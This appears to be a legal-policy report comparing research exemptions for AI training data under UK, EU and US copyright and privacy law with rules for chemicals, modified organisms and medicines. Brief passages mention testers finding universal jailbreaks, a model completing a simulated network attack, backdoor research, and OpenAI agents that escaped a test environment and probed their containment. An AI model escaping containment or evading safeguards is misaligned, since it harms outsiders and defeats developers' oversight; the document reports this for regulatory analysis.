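Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which ministers added in 2014, is the main British exception for text and data mining. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Researchers must acknowledge the source where practical, and they need the copyright owner's permission to pass the copies to anyone else or use them for another purpose. Publishers can't remove this right by contract.

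The test is the purpose of the research, not the kind of body that does it. A university linguist can rely on section 29A to copy ten thousand journal articles from the library's subscriptions and train a model of how scientific English has changed, but not if a software company is paying for the model in order to sell it. A frontier developer that copies books in Britain to train a commercial chatbot is outside the exception and needs a licence or some other defence.

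The section doesn't mention what the resulting model can do. A non-commercial project that trained a model on virology papers could meet every condition, even if the model turned out to give expert help with dangerous pathogens.

### Getty Images v Stability AI and training abroad

The limits of section 29A matter only if UK copyright law applies to the training. Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued the London company Stability AI in the High Court, alleging that it had copied millions of photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped this central claim by the end of the trial in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The court therefore did not decide whether training on the photographs in the UK without permission would have infringed copyright.

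Getty kept a narrower claim that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" imported into Britain. British law prohibits importing such copies, and an article made abroad can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, so software could qualify in principle. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a limited part of its trade mark claim, over early versions of the model that had produced images with its watermarks.

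In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The appeal doesn't cover Getty's claim about training. A complete win for Getty would affect the supply of models in Britain, but copying in another country would remain a matter for that country's courts.

A company that can rent computing power in several countries can choose where to train, and so largely choose which copyright law applies. Most university researchers use whatever machines their institution has. Section 29A's restrictions therefore most affect small British developers and academics with commercial sponsors, who rarely train the most capable models.

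The judgment may also have created a way around section 29A, which restricts what researchers do with their copies of the works. If the weights contain no copies, a university could train a model for non-commercial research and later transfer it to a company without passing on anything the section covers. A court would probably reject this arrangement if the university had planned the transfer from the start, because research would not have been its sole purpose. The transfer would be much harder to challenge if the company became interested only later.

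### The 2026 report on copyright and AI

In a consultation that opened in December 2024, ministers favoured a wider exception, similar to the EU's, that would let developers copy works for commercial training unless the rightsholder had reserved its rights. Only about 3% of respondents to the online questionnaire supported this option, and 88% wanted to require a licence in every case. Respondents chose to take part and many worked in the creative industries, so the figures measure organised opposition better than public opinion.

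Pressure also came from Parliament, where the House of Lords repeatedly tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to make developers disclose which works they had used. The government refused but accepted a duty to publish a report on copyright and AI, and an economic assessment, within nine months.

In the report, published in March 2026, the government wrote that it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence and watch how licensing and court cases developed before changing the law. It left section 29A unchanged. This was reasonable because neither side had good figures on the economic effects, but British start-ups still had to choose between buying licences and training abroad.

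### Research under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Data protection law has moved the other way. The 2025 Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. This includes technological development and applied research that meet the same test. Much of this wording comes from a recital in the EU's privacy regulation, but the British Act makes it part of the law itself.

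An organisation whose work qualifies gets several concessions:

- It can generally reuse personal data that it collected for another purpose, and keep the data for longer.
- It can ask people to consent to an area of research when it can't yet describe the exact project.
- It doesn't have to notify each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, though it must still protect their interests, for instance by publishing the information.
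- It can refuse requests to see, correct or delete data if granting them would prevent the research or seriously impair it.

The organisation still needs a lawful basis for using the data and must keep it secure. It must use anonymous data if that would serve the purpose. It can't rely on the research provisions if the work is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. It also can't rely on them if it will use the data to make decisions about particular people, unless the work is approved medical research. Any use of health records or other sensitive data under the research condition must also be in the public interest. The House of Lords voted to apply a public interest test to scientific research generally, but the Commons removed it.

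Training a commercial model could qualify as scientific research, at least in part. A team that uses forum posts to test a new explanation of how networks learn, and then publishes the result, is doing research in the ordinary sense, even if its employer hopes to profit. It is hard to call the work scientific if the company trains its next chatbot on the same posts just to improve the product. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, looks for signs such as testable hypotheses, ethical standards and published findings. Frontier training runs include many experiments, but companies now keep many of the results secret.

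A developer probably couldn't treat a whole training run as technological development, because the concessions depend on the purpose of each use of data. The experiments within a run might be research while producing a model for sale is not, in which case the company would need to justify the production without the concessions. The Act has no rule for dividing a single run that serves both purposes, so the regulator or a court will probably have to decide.

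Moving training abroad is also a weaker defence under data protection law than under copyright law. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal held that British data protection law could apply to Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of faces from the internet for a search tool used by foreign police. Frontier developers scrape data for a different purpose, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the law applies to them. But it at least gives a British regulator grounds to question a company about the personal data used to train an unreleased model, and fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

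### What voluntary access has produced

The best argument for the British approach is that the Institute has tested important models without any legal power to do so. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that testers from the Institute and its American counterpart had found ways around its safeguards, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request. Anthropic changed its defences as a result. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, while only selected partners could use the model. By October the Institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Narayan.

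A company may share more with testers who can't fine it, and the Institute can change its tests as soon as the models change. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan defended building expertise alongside legislation by citing the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament then created four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison also supports the Institute's critics, because the 1833 Act gave those inspectors the right to enter mills, and the Institute's hundred specialists have no equivalent right.

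Opponents of new powers also worry that developers will keep their best models out of Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure gives the worry some support. But Britain had no frontier AI statute, so the delays there must have had other causes. A rule limited to internal use would give a company less reason to withhold a product from British customers than a rule triggered by release.

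Companies have sometimes withheld access before release, and doing so broke no British law. Leading developers agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to let governments test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not given the Institute pre-release access. In 2025, according to TIME, Google gave the Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public launch.

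The Institute's access to models before release may now also depend on the US government. Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" this access, though he didn't say that anyone had threatened to end it. The US government now runs its own review of frontier models before release, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with it might hesitate to share a model with a foreign institute if American officials objected.

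The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to close the gaps the Committee lists and to give developers a statutory duty to prevent harm. A legal right of access would stop a company from refusing a test because it expected a bad result. But if the right began only when a company planned a release, the Institute would still depend on the company's goodwill for access to a model meant only for its own staff.

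## Copyright and privacy exemptions for training data in the EU and the US

Britain's copyright exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. The EU has a similar exception for research organisations, but a second one lets companies copy works too, unless the rightsholder objects. A German photographer's lawsuit has tested both EU exceptions, as well as the common worry that a company can use an exempt non-profit to gather material it couldn't have gathered itself.

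### Kneschke v LAION

In April 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a dataset from LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). When he asked LAION to remove them, it replied that it had no copies, only a database of links to images that anyone could see online.

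The dataset, LAION-5B, lists 5.85 billion images, with a web address and a caption for each. To make it, LAION started from an American list of addresses and captions, downloaded every picture, and used software to discard those that didn't match their captions. In doing so, LAION copied a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website in the second half of 2021, although the agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Stability AI later trained Stable Diffusion, the image generator in the Getty case, on parts of LAION-5B.

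Kneschke sued over that single download and lost in the first judgment, LG Hamburg (2024). The regional court accepted that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but held that Germany's research exception allowed it. The court reasoned that research includes preparatory steps towards later knowledge, and that giving a dataset away is non-commercial regardless of how others use it. It doubted that LAION could also have relied on the general exception, because the agency's ban might have been a valid objection.

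In December 2025, the appeal court gave LAION a wider victory, holding that both exceptions applied (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). An objection to the mining of works published online is valid only if it is machine-readable. The agency had written its ban in ordinary English, and Kneschke hadn't shown that software could read such a sentence in 2021, according to the court statement in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

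Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026) reports that Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION's work was not data mining because it compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. The presiding judge said that the court must refer any open question about the underlying directive to the EU's Court of Justice, and Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, called the court "poised" to do so. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision.

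### Article 3 and Article 4

The two German exceptions implement Articles 3 and 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive:

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any text and data mining |
| Lawful access to the work | Required | Required |
| Rightsholder's objection | Has no effect, and a contract can't override the exception | Ends the exception for that work |
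| Keeping the copies | For research, including checking results, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |

Neither article gives the rightsholder any payment.

The Hamburg rulings concern making a dataset, so they don't settle whether Article 4 covers training a model on it. A Munich court distinguished the two steps in November 2025, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data but not copies it makes during training, which do more than prepare for mining. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

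Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, has since taken a view more favourable to developers in Like Company v Google, in which a Hungarian publisher complains about Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar thought the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He answered them anyway, and concluded that the mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

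*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) highlights two limits in Szpunar's opinion. Developers may not take works from obvious pirate sites or bypass technical barriers, and they must respect objections. Szpunar would accept an objection in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The agency's ban might well succeed today under that test. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations.

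*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026) goes further than Szpunar, arguing that training a language model isn't copying because the model encodes statistical patterns instead of storing the text. If that is right, training needs no copyright exception, though collecting the data still does.

### Getting data through a non-profit

Suppose many photographers have objected to commercial mining. An AI company pays a non-profit to collect their pictures under Article 3, which applies despite such objections, and then trains on the result. Whether this is legal depends on what the non-profit gives the company and how much control the company has over the non-profit.

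The directive's condition on control excludes a body from Article 3 only if a company both has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. This rules out a foundation that its founder controls and that collects data for that founder alone, but it allows sponsorship. Stability AI helped to fund LAION-5B, but LAION published the dataset for everyone, and the appeal court found no decisive influence by any private company. Publishing the results also makes it hard to argue that a sponsor had preferential access to them.

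The condition on profit applies only to the organisation that collects the data. It must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A commercial data broker fails this test, but an organisation that qualifies keeps its status even if a company earns billions from its free dataset.

The directive also doesn't restrict who may use a published dataset. LAION recommends using the images only for research, but its Creative Commons licence doesn't require this, as the slides *Copyright and wrong* point out.

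The main limit on this route is that the dataset creator's right to copy doesn't pass to companies that use the dataset. LAION-5B saves a company the work of finding and sorting images, but it contains links, so the company must download the images again to train on them. That download is a new act of copying and needs its own exception, which will be Article 4. If a photographer added a machine-readable objection in 2023, a company downloading the picture in 2024 had to respect it, even though LAION had listed the picture two years earlier.

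A non-profit that passed on the image files themselves would also have legal trouble, since Article 3 covers copying for research but not distribution. German law allows sharing with a limited group for joint research or for checking the quality of research. A commercial partner can join such a project, because the directive's recitals accept public-private partnerships, but it couldn't take the files to train a product.

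Like the British exemption, Article 3 may do little to stop a model trained for research from being used commercially later. A university that gives a company the model's weights passes on copies of the training material only if the weights contain them. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, but a university model that memorised little could move into commercial use with little copyright risk.

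The EU AI Act doesn't close this gap. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with copyright law, but Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* explains that LAION isn't the provider of the models others train on its dataset. The Code of Practice covers crawlers that a signatory runs or has someone run on its behalf, but not those an independent non-profit runs for its own purposes. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) includes non-commercial and open-source models among the possible loopholes in the Act's rules.

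Some companies avoid the need for European exceptions by training elsewhere, and Getty's main claim in Britain failed for that reason. This approach may be getting riskier. In July 2026 a Munich court (LG München I, 2026) ordered the developer of a music generator to stop copying certain songs in the United States for training, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

### Research under the GDPR

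Copyright law may allow a developer to copy a picture that contains personal data, such as someone's face. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies as soon as the developer collects that data, even if it never releases a model. The GDPR has no blanket exemption for research, but it relaxes several rules for research.

The GDPR's concessions for research resemble Britain's. Article 5 lets researchers reuse personal data and store it for longer, and other articles limit the duty to inform people and their right to have data deleted. National law may also restrict people's rights to see or correct their data or to object to its use. As safeguards, Article 89 requires researchers to use no more data than the project needs and to replace names with codes where they can.

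How much of this a frontier developer could claim depends on what counts as research. Europe's data protection authorities have taken the term to mean a project that follows the methods and ethical standards of its field, which is narrower than the wording of Recital 159 suggests. As in Britain, work that only improves a product probably wouldn't qualify.

Companies have had little reason to test the point, because it suits them better to rely on a "legitimate interest" in processing personal data, which is allowed if the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. In May 2025 a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Moos (2025), in *Update Datenschutz*, notes that this was a summary review in urgent proceedings, so it doesn't settle the question. Meta had revised its plans after the EU's data protection board issued an opinion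 on AI models in December 2024, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that sued.

The European Commission proposed writing this practice into law in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. A new Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, and would give people an unconditional right to object. A related change would allow sensitive data, such as health details, to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to keep it out and removing it would take disproportionate effort.

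The package would also define scientific research in the GDPR's articles for the first time. The definition includes research that supports innovation and serves a commercial interest, but the work must also aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing and must follow ethical standards. A developer that keeps its training methods secret would struggle to show that aim, so the definition is stricter in this respect than Recital 159. Britain has already enacted a broad definition without such a requirement.

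These changes are still proposals. The regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026 came from a separate bill in the same package and did not change the GDPR's research rules.

### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no specific exception for data mining. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. Two lower courts had accepted it for AI training by July 2025 (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose, is more likely to qualify.

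Both rulings came from federal trial judges in San Francisco in June 2025. In Bartz v Anthropic, three authors sued over books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative and therefore a fair use, noting that the authors didn't claim Claude had given users copies of their books. He also ruled that Anthropic was entitled to scan printed books it had bought.

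But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections and kept them as a permanent library, and Alsup held that a plan to train on some of them didn't excuse this. The company settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement meant no appeals court would review Alsup's reasoning.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v Meta, which thirteen authors had brought over the Llama models. Chhabria agreed that the training was transformative but gave more weight to market harm than Alsup had. He reasoned that a model that can produce endless competing novels might ruin the market for a human author's books even if it never copies a sentence from them. The authors had offered no meaningful evidence of this harm, so Meta won. Chhabria warned that training without permission would be illegal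 in many other circumstances.

The two judges agreed about the purpose of training but disagreed about how much that purpose supports a fair use defense. Copying to build a direct rival is harder to defend. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Ross's appeal was the first about AI training to reach a federal appeals court.

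Fair use has no list of exempt bodies, so an American company doesn't need a university's status to claim it. A commercial purpose counts against the defence but doesn't rule it out. Where the data came from can matter more. Books3, one of the collections that Anthropic downloaded, was also part of The Pile, a dataset published by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, but Judge Alsup still treated those books as pirated copies.

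### What California's AB 2013 leaves out

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data before they make a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free. The summary covers matters such as where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted works or personal information. The law doesn't regulate what developers may copy. It has no research exemption, so a university that puts a chatbot online must publish a summary just as OpenAI must.

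The three exemptions cover systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft, and systems built for national security, military or defence purposes that only a federal body can use. A tool made solely to detect network intruders could qualify for the first exemption even if its developer had trained it on a large library of attack code. A general model with advanced hacking ability couldn't, because security isn't its only purpose.

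For frontier developers, the more important limit is that AB 2013 covers only systems for members of the public, and a company's affiliates don't count as the public. OpenAI would therefore not have to publish a summary of the training data for the internal-only model that did most of the hacking in July 2026.

### Lawful data and dangerous models

None of these laws depends on what the finished model can do. A company could license every textbook, subscribe to every journal, remove every name from its training data, and still produce a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. Szpunar wrote of his own field that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

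A virology publisher that reserved its rights under Article 4 might occasionally keep hazardous material out of a commercial model. But publishers reserve their rights in order to sell licences, so a developer could pay to use the papers. A research organisation could copy the same papers under Article 3 despite the reservation.

Copyright and privacy laws are especially poorly suited to governing the use of virus genomes as training data. A natural genetic sequence has no author, so copyright doesn't normally protect it, and viruses have no privacy rights. The GDPR treats human genetic data as sensitive, but only to protect the people the data describes.

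A few rules take account of hazardous data. President Biden's revoked order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, though it didn't restrict the sequences themselves. The EU's Code of Practice mentions filtering training data as one way for signatories to make a model safer. Export controls in the EU and the US cover some technical information for producing dangerous pathogens and chemical weapons, but both exempt basic research and published information, which is what most training sets contain.

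Developers sometimes voluntarily leave hazardous data out of training. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model's weights and many of the excluded genomes are public, so someone else could train it further on those genomes.

Filtering training data is less effective against hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill. Reinforcement learning then builds on that skill with practice tasks. Developers can write many of these tasks themselves, and using those doesn't require a copyright exception or anyone's personal data.

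## How the law of chemicals, modified organisms and medicines limits research exemptions

Unlike the research exemptions in copyright and privacy law, laws on hazardous chemicals, genetically modified organisms and new medicines take account of how dangerous the result might be. They let researchers handle otherwise restricted substances and organisms, but on conditions that a regulator can check, such as a maximum weight or a list of the people with access.

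### Small quantities and listed customers under REACH

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006, makes companies register any substance they manufacture or import in quantities of one tonne a year or more. It also restricts some hazardous substances and requires authorisation to use others. Scientific research is exempt from the restrictions and the authorisation requirement if it takes place under "controlled conditions" and involves less than one tonne of the substance a year. A chemist can therefore study a few grams of a restricted solvent without telling the regulator.

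The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which administers much of REACH, explains both conditions in its *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development* (2017). The one-tonne limit applies to each legal entity that makes or imports the substance, so a company can't increase its allowance by opening more laboratories, although separate subsidiaries might each have their own allowance. Conditions count as controlled if the researchers have procedures that limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as giving only qualified staff access and collecting the waste. Researchers should control exposure if they know the substance's hazards and minimise it if they don't.

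Companies that are developing a product often need more than a tonne of a substance. Article 9, reproduced in *Exemption from the general obligation to register* (2016), lets them skip registration for five years if they notify ECHA. They must identify themselves and the substance, estimate the quantity and list any customers taking part. Work can begin two weeks later unless ECHA objects. The quantity has no fixed limit, but companies may make only as much as the research needs. The restrictions and authorisation rules still apply unless they specifically exempt this kind of research.

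ECHA can also attach conditions. It can limit who handles the substance, make the company collect whatever is left when the exemption ends, and ask for shipping and disposal records that trace the material. It can also forbid supply to the general public, by which it means the public anywhere in the world. A European manufacturer that exports more than a tonne a year for research abroad must either list its foreign customers or register the substance.

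ECHA can extend the exemption by up to five years if the research programme justifies it, or by up to ten if the substance is only for developing medicines or never goes on the market. An in-house substance can therefore stay unregistered for fifteen years. Such a long exemption is reasonable for a chemical that only the company's own workers can touch, but an AI model kept in-house can still reach other people's systems over the internet.

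ECHA must keep the notices confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often companies stretch the exemption.

### Research on chemical weapons agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows limited research even on the chemicals in its most dangerous category, Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. The rules appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. A country may use these chemicals only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, or for protective work such as testing gas masks. It may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

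Production has its own limits:

| Where | Limit per year | Purposes | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | The country's one-tonne total | All four | Yes |
| One further facility | 10 kg | Protective | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Laboratories | Less than 100 g each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

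A country must declare a new facility of the first three kinds at least 180 days before it starts work. Each year the country reports what the facility made and used, and what it plans for the following year. Inspectors visit the site and monitor it with instruments. At the 10 kg facilities, they also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals.

The Convention limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility as well as the output. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, a limit an inspector can check even when the vessel is empty.

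The exemption for small laboratories probably reflects the cost of inspecting every laboratory for quantities too small to supply an army. Ten thousand laboratories would each have to make 100 grams to reach the national limit of one tonne. The exemption can't rest on the amounts being harmless, because 100 grams of a nerve agent could kill many people.

These limits don't stop a government that hides its work. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent, which Britain says Russia secretly produced. The Convention bans any toxic chemical made as a weapon, but the member states didn't add Novichoks to Schedule 1 until 2019, so the declarations and inspections for listed chemicals didn't cover them before then.

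### Four risk classes for modified micro-organisms

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) has no general exemption for research. It covers universities and companies that work with genetically modified micro-organisms, such as altered bacteria and viruses, in laboratories and other contained premises. It exempts only certain techniques and listed organisms that meet its safety criteria. Its duties begin before the first experiment and mostly end once an organism is lawfully on the market, where other rules apply. This is nearly the reverse of the EU AI Act, whose main duties for models begin when a model is placed on the market.

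A laboratory must notify the authorities before it first uses its premises for this work. What it owes after that depends on the risk:

- Class 1 (no or negligible risk): it keeps a record of its risk assessment and can start without further notice.
- Class 2 (low risk): it notifies the authorities of the work. It can start at once if the premises have already been through this process for class 2 or higher, and otherwise after 45 days if they don't object.
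- Classes 3 and 4 (moderate and high risk): it needs written consent. The authorities have 45 days to decide if they have already approved the premises for work in that class or a higher one, and 90 days if they haven't.

Each class also has its own level of containment. The laboratory classifies its own work, but the authorities check the classification. They can change the class, set a time limit or stop the work. If the class is in doubt, the laboratory must take the stricter precautions until it has enough evidence to justify lighter ones.

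The laboratory must report an accident immediately, even if nobody has been hurt, because an accident is a significant, unintended release that could be hazardous. By contrast, three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report under California's SB 53 require actual harm.

A European Commission report, summarised by Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, gives limited evidence of how the system works in practice. It is based on information from 26 member states for 2009 to 2014. Most of the work was in class 1 or 2 and little was in class 3 or 4, so the strictest checks affected only a small part of the field. Because the figures come from governments, they can't show how often laboratories put risky work in too low a class.

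The EU's first directive on genetically modified micro-organisms, in 1990, treated small-scale, non-commercial research as a separate category and gave 10 litres of culture as an example of small scale. A 1998 amendment replaced this distinction by scale and purpose with four risk classes.

### New medicines and the 30-day wait

US law generally bans the sale of a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (2012) lets an unapproved medicine go to researchers for a trial if the sponsor, usually the manufacturer, has an application in effect. The procedure therefore works as a conditional research exemption.

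A sponsor who wants to test a new drug on people must file an application with the FDA that includes a plan for the study. The FDA's 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* required sponsors to promise that they wouldn't start before the application took effect and that an ethics board would review the study. An application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency allows an earlier start or imposes a "clinical hold". Until it takes effect, no investigator may give the drug to anyone, according to FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*.

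If the FDA doesn't respond, the trial can begin. The agency therefore can't block research by leaving applications unread, but it may miss a danger. The FDA acknowledged in 1987 that the process gives reviewers little time to decide.

eCFR's *Applicability* exempts some studies of drugs already lawfully on sale from needing an application. Doctors already know much about the risks of these drugs, so there is less reason to check the studies in advance.

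Companies can avoid the American rules by running early trials abroad. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, senior official Karim Mikhail writes that the agency is less able to oversee safety when trials move overseas. Mikhail says first-phase trials that can take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China. A 30-day wait can't explain most of that difference. Mikhail also blames unclear requirements, which lead companies to submit more data than necessary for fear of a hold, and delays in steps such as contracting with hospitals and enrolling patients after the FDA has let a trial proceed.

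In September 2026 the FDA launched a pilot programme in which it reviews parts of an application as they become ready, so that companies can fix problems sooner (FDA, 2026). The pilot keeps the 30-day period.

### Five devices

Between them, the four systems use five devices to limit research:

| Device | REACH | Chemical Weapons Convention | Contained-use directive | US drug law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
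| Cap on scale | One tonne a year for scientific research | One tonne per country, with lower limits for most sites | No general cap | No fixed cap, but the sponsor files a plan |
| Containment | Controlled conditions, and limits on who has access | Approved sites and small vessels | Four levels | Supply only to investigators named in the application |
| Notice | Two weeks before product research | 180 days before a declared facility opens | Up to 90 days, depending on class | 30 days |
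| Expiry | Five years for product research, if not extended | None, but yearly declarations | Authorities can set a time limit | No fixed date, but the FDA can halt a study |
| Stricter terms as danger rises | Minimise exposure if the hazards are unknown | Inspections depend on risk | Consent for classes 3 and 4 | Hold if the risk is unreasonable |

None of them exempts research on the strength of its purpose alone, as Article 2(6) of the AI Act does.

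### Reading the AI Act through REACH

Pistillo takes the tests for "scientific research" under the AI Act from REACH: laboratory scale, controlled conditions and a purpose other than developing a product. Most of the examples of such research are small. Researchers have trained models with hidden "backdoors", which make a model misbehave when given a certain signal, to test whether safety training removes them. OpenAI trained models similar in design to GPT-2, a 2019 system, and forced most of their weights to zero to make their computation easier to follow. Google DeepMind helped build a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. Pistillo suggests that the law may regulate such research lightly partly because an accident under controlled conditions would probably do less damage.

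Pistillo's own objections are that very large projects can be pure science and that research can later become part of a product. Pistillo adds that the EU may want to use its most capable AI systems for very large scientific projects, and that the description of scientific research in EU privacy law doesn't mention scale.

The objection about large projects is the weaker one, because losing an exemption doesn't prohibit a project. A laboratory that makes two tonnes of a chemical for pure science usually has to register it, and a large AI project would likewise have to meet whatever duties the Act sets.

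The purpose objection is harder to answer, and REACH is less helpful here than Pistillo's comparison suggests. ECHA states that product research below one tonne a year also counts as scientific research. So for small quantities, the legal category depends on the amount and the conditions, not on what the researchers hope to make. A court that followed REACH closely would exempt a small, well-contained experiment meant to improve a commercial chatbot. That would conflict with Recital 25 of the AI Act, which treats product-oriented research separately.

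A court could not derive a suitable computation limit from REACH, because one tonne of a chemical has no equivalent in FLOP. Legislators would have to choose a limit, and it would go out of date. A kilogram of sarin is as toxic now as it was in 1997, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Someone can also adapt a capable open-weight model to a dangerous task with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it.

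A court could borrow the requirement of controlled conditions more easily, because it doesn't depend on a number. If the court applied it to OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, it would have to decide whether a test environment was controlled when agents had already got out of it in May.

REACH's treatment of product research may be more useful for AI than its definition of science. Chemical companies get a generous exemption, but it expires, and the regulator knows about the work and who has access. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts product research before marketing or use without any of these conditions.

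### Copies and unknown abilities

Inspectors can check for theft of a nerve agent by weighing the stock and comparing it with the records. A similar check wouldn't reveal the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original unchanged. A rule that the developer must collect or destroy what is left when an exemption ends would also be hard to verify, since nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

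Computing equipment is easier to count. Large clusters of chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so a limit on them could work somewhat like the Convention's limit on reaction vessels. It would help reveal large training runs and large numbers of agents, but not a stolen model running on a few machines.

Modified micro-organisms are a closer comparison to AI than chemicals are, because they can also multiply. The EU directive notes that organisms released in one country may reproduce and spread to others, so it focuses on preventing escape and on checking the most dangerous work before it starts. These methods suit AI better than a weight limit does, although OpenAI's agents in effect searched for flaws in their containment, which bacteria don't do.

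A model's abilities may also be unknown until someone tests it. A chemist usually knows which substance is in the flask, and a biologist can estimate the risk of a modified virus from the original strain and the change made to it. An AI developer can make only a rough estimate from earlier models and the planned computation, and training can change a model's abilities from one week to the next, so a single classification at the start would not be enough. The directive partly addresses this by requiring laboratories to review their assessments periodically and tell the authorities about new information that significantly affects the risk.

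A waiting period is harder to apply to AI. If a developer's staff had to wait 30 days to use each new snapshot of a model, the snapshot would often be obsolete before they could start. The law could instead let the developer file one notice for a whole training programme and update it when the risks changed, much as one drug application can cover several studies.

Drug developers deal with unknown dangers in stages, starting with laboratory and animal tests and then giving low doses to a few people who have agreed to take the risk. An AI developer can test smaller or earlier versions first, but these may lack the abilities that matter. To measure hacking ability, testers also have to let the model hack, and if it escapes, it may harm outsiders who haven't agreed to the risk. The developer must therefore contain the model before tests can show how much containment it needs.

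The directive's rule for cases of doubt fits this problem best because it requires the stricter precautions first. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it restricted Astra on preliminary evidence. A legal duty to do the same would delay some work on models that turned out to be harmless, but the developer could end the delay by producing evidence that the stricter precautions were unnecessary.

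## How to word an exemption for AI research

Laws on chemicals, modified organisms and medicines attach conditions to research that a regulator can check. AI laws mostly don't, and they usually leave the developer to make the first decision about whether its own work is exempt:

| Law or measure | When duties begin | What it leaves out | Who first decides | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
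| EU AI Act, scientific research | Marketing or putting into service | Systems and models made and put into service solely for science | The developer | Other EU law |
| EU AI Act, development | Marketing or putting into service | Research, testing and development before that point | The developer | Other EU law, and the rules on real-world tests |
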